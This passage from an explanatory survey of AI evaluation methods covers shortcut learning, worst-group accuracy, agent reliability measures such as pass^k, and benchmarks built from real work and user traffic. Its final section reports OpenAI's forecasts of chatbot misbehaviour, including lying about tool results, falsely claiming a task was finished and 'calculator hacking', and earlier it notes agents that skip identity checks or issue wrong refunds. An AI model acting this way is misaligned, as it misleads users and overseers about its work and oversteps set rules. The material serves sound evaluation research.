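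The reversal in the real data is probably systematic, because chance disagreements would not carry over to models that were not used in the selection. It was also much stronger in smaller subsets, with a correlation of −0.99 for 30,000 X-rays. Wrong labels may explain some of it, because a better model's predictions match wrong labels less often. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the most often misclassified examples generally show little correlation, but the correlation for the 5,000 most misclassified X-rays was −0.40.

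The largest such subsets in the other datasets ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to 47% of a set of online comments. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the line "is often an artifact" of averaging, but the published abstract says only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. A hospital has good reason to check patient groups separately, but it can't use these percentages to estimate how many patients are at risk.

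### Shifts that leave the shortcut in place

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that data from a new source reveals a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. They derive the conditions for this and show that, under those conditions, models' accuracy on the original data no longer correlates strongly and positively with their accuracy on the new data. Most of the popular benchmarks they examine still show this correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks are the wrong tests for detecting reliance on shortcuts.

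Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a network that looked for collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If a second hospital's X-rays also come mostly from treated patients, a network that looks for tubes will do well at both hospitals but still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

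This argument about shortcuts is sound, but the line can still be useful. Someone placing wildlife cameras at a new site may only want to know which model will make the fewest mistakes there, and they can use a benchmark with a line to find out if the new site resembles the tested ones. The absence of a line also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. Miller and colleagues found a weak line when they added random noise to CIFAR-10, but a much closer fit (R² of 0.93) when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs. A hospital testing for the chest-tube shortcut needs X-rays of collapsed lungs without tubes, however well the line fits.

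### Worst-group accuracy

When testers know which groups matter, they can run a stratified test and report the lowest result. The CivilComments dataset in WILDS does this for programs that detect toxic online comments. For comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, the tester measures accuracy separately on toxic and harmless comments. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but the lowest of these 16 rates was 56.0%.

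Groups like this often combine a label with a feature that usually appears with another label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a collection of celebrity photographs that contains very few blond men. Networks that predict hair colour typically learn to treat being a man as a sign of not being blond, which lowers average accuracy only slightly but causes errors on the blond men.

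Developers can train for the worst group directly with Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. On CivilComments, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the other nine WILDS datasets, it did no better than ordinary training. Most of those test models on hospitals, cameras or users that are absent from the training data, so the method can't give them extra weight.

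The lowest of many scores is also partly due to chance. If a program were right 80% of the time in all 16 groups, and the tester had 100 comments from each, the lowest measured rate would average about 73%. A tester should therefore publish the size of each group and measure the lowest-scoring group again on new data.

Measuring accuracy by group also requires someone to label the groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested choosing models by their group accuracy on validation data. On one difficult dataset with correct group labels, the model with the highest validation score was also the best on the test data. When a program estimated the labels instead, validation scores had no meaningful relation to test scores, and choosing by them was about as good as picking a model at random.

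### Inputs from unknown classes

The tests so far assume that the right answer is among the model's options. A network trained to tell cats from dogs has to call a horse one or the other, unless something flags the picture as unfamiliar. To check the flagging, testers mix pictures of unknown classes with pictures of known ones and score each for unfamiliarity, for example as one minus the network's highest probability. They then count how many pictures of each kind score above a threshold.

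A detector's test results can look better than its results in use. Suppose it flags 80% of unfamiliar pictures and 5% of ordinary ones, and 1% of a clinic's pictures are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 pictures, it will flag 80 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so 86% of its warnings will be false.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they contain a shortcut feature that the model relies on. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates unfamiliar inputs that contain such a feature from those that don't. For example, a network that recognises water birds partly by the water may confidently find one in a picture of an empty lake. A tester who tries only pictures that look nothing like the training data will miss this weakness.

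### Scoring driving predictors

Testers can also create a shift from existing data by dividing it differently. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) do this for programs that predict how road users will move. They took about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and held out 15% for testing in three different ways. One test set has the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, whom the team deletes before testing. Another has the scenes with the highest risk scores, and the third has unusual road layouts. A random split is the control.

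Each model gets a score for quality and one for stability. For each measure of error, the score is

√[(reference error / model error on familiar scenes) × (reference error / model error on held-out scenes)]

and the team averages it over five measures and the three shifts. For quality, the reference is a naive program that sees neither the map nor other road users. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on the random split.

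Wayformer's best guess at a final position, for example, was off by 2.72 metres on familiar road layouts and 2.93 metres on unusual ones. The naive program was off by 8.04 and 7.68 metres, so Wayformer's quality score on this measure is 2.78. On the random split, Wayformer's errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres, so its stability score is 0.82.

The first two columns of the table below show the published scores, averaged over the three shifts. The last column shows how often a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's real path in the held-out risky scenes.

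| Model | Quality | Stability | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.2% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 7.8% |
| Naive program | 1.00 | 1.03 | 5.3% |

The naive program is the most stable because its accuracy was already low. The unusual layouts also favored it, because they were mostly straight roads, where its position errors were smaller than on the random split. AutoBot is the least stable, and its collision rate was 45% higher in the risky scenes than in familiar ones. A carmaker that chose by stability would reject AutoBot, even though its predictions still caused the fewest collisions of the five in the risky scenes.

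Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split but attribute all the differences to the shift. Retraining with a different random seed could easily reverse small differences, such as MTR's 0.99 against SceneTransformer's 0.97.

### Models trained on much of the web

These comparisons depend on knowing what data a model was trained on. That is easy for a driving predictor trained only on selected Waymo scenes. It is much harder for a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on much of the public web, because its training data may include ObjectNet, the Camelyon17 slides or many similar images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the test data can leak even into evaluations designed to prevent it.

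*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) tests how much a model depends on having seen a style of picture in training. It trains versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on web data without either natural photographs or drawings and other artistic renditions. Much of CLIP's accuracy on a style came from training on examples of that style. The larger datasets that Taori and colleagues found beneficial may therefore have helped partly because some of the extra pictures resembled those in the shifted test.

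Salaudeen and colleagues had the same problem when they tested general vision-language models on their selected subsets without further training. The reversal disappeared, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They decline to call these models robust because the models may have trained on all the images or on none of them, and in either case there is no meaningful distinction between ordinary and shifted data.

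Effective robustness has the same weakness. Miller and colleagues found that models pre-trained on ImageNet and used on CIFAR-10 without further training followed a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10. A foundation model above the old line may be more robust, or it may have trained on more of the shifted data.

Comparisons between groups remain more informative, because a difference in accuracy between two groups of patients matters whatever data the model trained on. A hospital can still test the effect of a change of place or time by using records it has never published or cases that arose after the model's training ended. If it fine-tunes the model on its own patients' records, it can compare accuracy on its patients with accuracy on a second hospital's, as long as neither hospital's records were in the original training data. Public datasets are still useful for finding faults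 because contamination normally raises scores, so a low score is a bad sign whether or not the model trained on the dataset.

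## Repeating the same task many times

Most of the tests described so far run a model once on each input. That is enough for an image classifier, which normally gives the same photograph the same label every time. But a language model may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. When the model runs an agent, one different token early in a task can lead to a different web search and eventually a different result.

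Developers can often turn off this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model take the most probable token every time. The results still vary somewhat. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and the order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model picks.

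A tester who runs each task once can't distinguish a task the model always solves from one it solves half the time. The average over many tasks is still a fair estimate of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model fails the same tasks every time or different ones on each run.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures make this difference visible. On a given task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

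pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

The tester averages each measure over all the tasks.

Suppose two models have an average accuracy of 90%. One always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. The other solves each task nine times in ten, so its pass@4 is 99.99%, but its pass^4 is only 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The better choice depends on whether anything checks the results. A programmer with good automatic tests can run the second model until a solution passes, and will almost always get one. An airline whose agent issues refunds without review would probably prefer the first model, because staff can learn which requests it fails and handle those themselves.

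These two models are the extremes. If a model's average accuracy is *a*, its pass^k can't be higher than *a*. It also can't be lower than *a*^*k*, because the average of several *k*th powers is never less than the *k*th power of the average. At 90% accuracy, pass^4 must be between 66% and 90% and pass^10 between 35% and 90%, and only repeated runs can narrow these ranges.

Estimating pass^k takes at least *k* runs of each task, and a few more make the estimate more reliable. Suppose a model succeeds in five of six runs. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average because the observed success rate is noisy. The standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of four runs in which every run succeeded. Six runs give 15 such groups, and five of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 5/15, or 33%.

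Even so, a few runs provide little information about any single task. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a model that succeeds in five out of five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45% on that task. The measures become informative when the tester averages them over many tasks.

By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will fail more than half of all 23-step jobs, if its mistakes are independent and it never corrects one. Both assumptions can be wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. So if an agent makes a mistake 10% of the time, a second copy that checks its work will miss more than the 10% of those mistakes expected if the two failed independently.

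### Outcome consistency

Researchers at Princeton University wanted a measure of how repeatable an agent's results are, separate from how accurate it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each of *T* tasks several times and write *p̂ₜ* for the share of runs in which the agent solves task *t*. Outcome consistency is

(1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

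A task contributes 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which equals (2*p̂* − 1)².

A model gets the same score under this formula for failing a task every time as for solving it every time. The table adds a useless model to the earlier two.

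| Invented models | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Solves every task nine times in ten | 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 0.64 |
| Never solves anything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The measure also isn't fully separate from accuracy. An agent with 95% average accuracy can't score below 0.81, since it doesn't fail often enough to be very inconsistent, while an agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. A small number of runs also raises the score. With five runs per task, an agent whose results were all coin flips would average 0.2 instead of 0. A buyer should therefore consider outcome consistency only alongside accuracy, and compare scores only when they are based on the same number of runs.

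The best source for the Princeton consistency scores is the version of the paper in the proceedings of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, because an earlier preprint had a mistake in the consistency calculation. In the proceedings version, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding the mistake.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and turned them into twelve measurements:

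- Consistency covers whether the agent gets the same result each time, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is the agent's accuracy after a change in its working conditions, divided by its ordinary accuracy and capped at 1.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do.

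The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, which tests web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In the second, τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent handles customer service for an airline and passes a task if the booking database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

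Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed that setting. The team then tested three kinds of change. A language model rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typing errors and abbreviations of a hurried customer. A program made tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example by timing out. The team also renamed the tools' functions and changed the format of dates and data.

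Outcome consistency was low to modest for all the models, and agents solved many tasks on some runs but not others. They mostly used the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The cost of a task also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, which makes it hard for a company to budget.

Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed or changed format, but they differed widely in how well they handled reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive. One possible reason is that a failed tool returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while an agent that misreads a request gets no warning. The faults may also have been too easy, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

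The paraphrases weren't always equivalent to the originals either. In one example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A paraphrase mentions both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. This makes the task easier, and other paraphrases may make tasks harder, so some of the differences between models could come from the paraphrases' content rather than their style.

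The study's main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Accuracy climbed steadily over the same period, according to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the study's website.

This evidence is good for consistency, where the scores had plenty of room to rise. It is weaker for the overall score, because two of the three robustness measurements were already close to their maximum for most models. τ-bench also has only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for almost 4% of a score. The study includes no models released after spring 2026, so it can't show whether later ones are more consistent.

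Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. The consistency formula could also explain this, since a small model that fails the hard tasks every time gets the highest consistency score on them. Comparing pass^k would help distinguish between these explanations because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

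The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare but serious harm. They used a language model to judge the violations, and it may have made mistakes.

Checking for violations also catches failures that a count of successes misses. An agent might change a booking correctly but skip the identity check, and pass^k on τ-bench would count that run as a success because the database is right. Pan and colleagues argue that unauthorised actions should count as failures, and so should correct answers based on unsound reasoning. They would count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks the evidence to answer and passes the question to a person.

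### Calibration and discrimination

An unreliable agent is much easier to work with if it can tell users which results to check. The Princeton team asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task and measured two properties of the ratings.

Good calibration means that an agent solves about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. To measure it, the tester sorts the *N* tasks into groups by confidence and computes

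1 − Σ (*n_b*/*N*) |*ȳ_b* − *c̄_b*|

where group *b* has *n_b* tasks, an average confidence of *c̄_b* and a success rate of *ȳ_b*.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. This is the same AUC as in the previous section's pneumonia study, with successes in place of sick patients. A score of 1 means every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

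An agent can be good at either one without the other. The table compares two agents that Rabanser and colleagues describe, assuming each is right on 70 of 100 tasks. The team measures overall predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Confidence ratings | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
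|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a company decide which results to check. The second agent's ratings are too low when it succeeds and too high when it fails, but a company could still catch every mistake by accepting the results rated above 50% and having people check the rest.

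In the Princeton study, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did well on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. For research tasks like those in GAIA, a user can therefore put more trust in a new model's estimate of how many answers are right, but not in its indication of which ones are wrong.

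Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look badly calibrated. If an agent solves a task and says it is confident, but the answer key is wrong, the tester records an overconfident failure. Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, most clearly in calibration.

### Would a better model make these measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately, despite the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable. They accept the objection for a model with perfect accuracy, which would always be consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence. But they reply that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing. Two agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users. If an agent fails on a fixed set of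 tasks, its developers can find and fix the cause or keep it away from those tasks. They can't do this if the failures change from run to run.

At 60% accuracy, pass^4, the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed, can be anything from 13% to 60%, so accuracy alone leaves it very uncertain. At 99% accuracy, the range is only 96% to 99%, and measuring four attempts adds little. But many agents repeat the same kind of task far more than four times. For 100 attempts at 99% accuracy, the range is 37% to 99%. A company that uses a model all day could ignore the difference between accuracy and pass^k only if the model were very close to perfect.

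How much inconsistency matters also depends on whether a person checks the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because programmers review the suggestions. Giving the same answer every time would be a fault in a tool that suggests ideas.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies the standard of succeeding every time to questions that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts need no tools or web searches, so the results reflect the model rather than the software around it.

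Each family consists of a seed question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. GSM-Symbolic also tested models on rewritten questions, but it averaged the scores, so a model could make up for failing one version by solving another. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the team sampled each prompt six times.

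The benchmark covers 18 models. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. They completed an average of 85.8% of question families, which required every attempt at every variant to succeed, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success was enough, so they were able to answer the questions they missed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both single attempts (97.8%) and families (92.4%). According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 73.7% of families and the weakest model 18.6%.

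Some of this drop comes from requiring 16 right answers in a row. If Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of getting each answer wrong, it would complete about 70% of families. It did much better, so its mistakes must be concentrated in relatively few families. This is encouraging for users, because it is easier to avoid a few kinds of question than to guard against mistakes that could occur anywhere.

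Most of the difficult questions involve pictures. Visual perception errors caused 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% miscounted objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Of the 136 families, 79 include an image, so the results for the other 57 are more relevant to a company that uses a model only for text.

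With 136 families, chance can also move a score by several points. For a score of 92.4%, the normal approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is far larger than that, but smaller differences between leading models may be due to chance.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate seed question four times on five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They did this to remove questions that were too easy to tell models apart, which is reasonable for a leaderboard, but it makes the failure rates much higher than they would be for a random sample of easy questions.

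In an invented example, the five models always answer 950 of 1,000 easy questions correctly, and at least one of them fails on each of the other 50. A new model gets 10% of those 50 wrong and none of the 950. Its error rate is 0.5% on all 1,000 questions but 10% on a benchmark made only from the 50.

The selection can also hide failures. If a newer model has a weakness that none of the five had, the team may have thrown out the questions that would have exposed it.

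The way the questions were selected may also affect the ranking. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so more of the questions may target weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's two newest models scored highest on single attempts. They may well be the best at these tasks, but a fairer comparison would score them separately on the questions that OpenAI's older model had failed. Google is running a contest until 15 December for more questions that current models get wrong, and any winning questions added would be selected in the same way.

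Some of the seed questions were probably selected only because of a chance error. If each of the 20 answers to a question had only a 1% chance of being wrong, the question would still have had an 18% chance of being selected. Models will mostly get such questions right when they try them again, which makes the benchmark easier than its selection rule suggests.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that each seed question was answered correctly by at least three of four human raters, whose average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. The top five models scored higher on single attempts, although they also had to answer the variants. A person with the raters' average accuracy who made mistakes at random would get all four prompts in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that leading models are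 inconsistent on questions they can answer, but not that people would be more consistent.

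## Tests built from real work and real user traffic

To estimate how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, a tester needs a representative test, with tasks that are sampled from those the system will handle or that closely match them. A benchmark made of questions that earlier models failed can't provide this estimate.

### How to make a test representative

Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether a model can answer its customers' emails. The tester first has to define the population of tasks, such as every email customers sent in the past year, and decide whether to count emails or the staff time they take. If 90% of the emails are address changes and 10% are claims that take staff 20 times as long, a model that handles every address change and no claims succeeds on 90% of emails but covers only 31% of the working time.

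Next, the tester draws a random sample of the emails. Each email has the same chance of selection, so confusing and badly written ones turn up about as often as they do at work. A convenience sample, such as the examples in the staff training manual, probably leaves most of those out. If an important kind of email is rare, the tester can draw extra examples of it and reweight the results.

The model also needs the resources staff would have, such as the customer's records and the software for changing a policy. The grading has to reflect what the customer needs, because a reply may look nothing like the one staff sent and still solve the problem, or look very similar but state the wrong amount.

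### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to assess traits such as personality that they couldn't observe directly. Claims about a model's "reasoning" or "safety" raise the same problem.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examine the GSM8K arithmetic benchmark, which its creators offered as a way to study reasoning. But a model also needs to understand the text and calculate correctly, so it may get a question wrong because of a multiplication error. It may also get one right because it saw the question in training. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but want more support for claims about logical reasoning.

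Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% relied at least partly on convenience samples, and 17.1% used any random sampling. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% included evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. These figures are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

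Convenience samples, such as questions taken from existing exams, can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Position*, criticise medical benchmarks for relying on licensing-exam questions. These questions usually supply the relevant facts about a patient, but a doctor has to find out which facts are relevant.

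Real tasks can still be a poor sample of the work a model will be used for. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, but the research group Epoch AI points out that it mainly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known Python projects. A company with a large private codebase in another language would learn little from it about how a model would perform on that code, even if no model had seen the answers.

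### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on work that people do for a living. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their past work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. A task takes an expert seven hours on average and comes with the files needed to do it.

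The main results cover 220 of the tasks. Experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional, nine times per model on each task. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The best model in later results reached roughly 74%.

Two graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons, so a single verdict is weak evidence. The average over all 220 tasks is much steadier, with a 95% margin of error of at most about 6.6 points from the choice of tasks. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

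GDPval resembles paid work far more than an exam does, but the 47.6% result doesn't measure the share of these jobs that the model could do. The experts chose which of their tasks to submit, and each occupation has the same weight however many people work in it. The tasks leave out work that depends on private data, in-house software or conversations with colleagues. Each prompt also gives the full context at the start, whereas employees often have to find out what a client wants. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

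The test conditions affected the score too. Black squares had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDF files. Prompting the model to check its work, partly by viewing the files as images, eliminated the squares and raised its results by five points. A company with better instructions or tools than the testers had could therefore get better work from the same model.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs newer models on the 220 tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm has a panel of judges compare pairs of models' outputs, then converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons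 with the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1600.

A buyer also needs to know how often the work is good enough to use, which a comparison between models doesn't measure. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about professional documents, comes closer to measuring this by giving credit only when an answer meets every criterion experts set. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. Like pass^k, this rule is very demanding. It makes sense if one wrong figure would make the document unusable, but not if a colleague could correct the figure in a minute.

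### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software is a good place to compare an automatic grade with the human judgment it replaces. Programmers submit changes to a shared project as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied these decisions in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

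The adjusted scores were on average 24 points lower than the scores from automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Some of these didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human-written changes and could be off by about 13 points either way. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. In the example, the adjusted score of 50% would rise to 62% if the true figure were 55%, and fall to 42% if it were 81%.

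METR also assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests. It found an exception in only one of the 27 tasks it checked, but the overly narrow tests that OpenAI's audit found affect about a tenth of the whole benchmark, so the 24-point gap may be somewhat too large. The assumption doesn't affect the finding about pull requests that passed.

The agents had one attempt each, while a human programmer can usually revise a pull request after the maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems, and it doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

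The study's newest model dates from 2025, and it's hard to tell from five models how fast acceptance was improving. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, and the blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* questions whether it rose at all. The post also notes that the length of task models could complete half the time fell from 50 minutes to 8 when judged by the maintainers' standard.

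Newer models do better on a benchmark that copies this standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from maintainers of 36 projects, who also listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where a useful test should fail.

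In one task, an agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function to print the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. The output was correct, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the benchmark's main set, 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, partly because the newer version gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The main set contains the 100 hardest of the 150 tasks, so neither score estimates how often a maintainer would accept an agent's work on an ordinary request. Cognition,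 which created the benchmark, sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private.

A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes by agents that were meant to fix performance problems. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes had needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would have. The agents' changes that later needed a fix looked much like their other changes at the time of merging.

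*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests by five agents and by people. On several measures, quality varied more between agents than between agents and people. An average for AI-written code may therefore not apply to the agent a company plans to use, so the company should test that agent.

### Simulating a deployment

A company that already runs a popular chatbot has a very good source of representative inputs for its next model, namely the conversations that users are having with the current one. OpenAI announced a way of using them in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. The method has five steps:

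1. The team draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message, removes the rest, and strips out identifying information.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list and fixes the grading instructions. A grader model then counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and these rates are the forecast.
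5. After the release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts may not hold for that traffic.

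Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are harmful content or harmful ways of treating the user, such as hate, help with violent crime and reinforcing delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. In one of the nine, calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

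The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate, and the third got the direction right. The last two predicted a fall when the rate rose, and the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models, so for a true rate of 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

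### How good were the forecasts?

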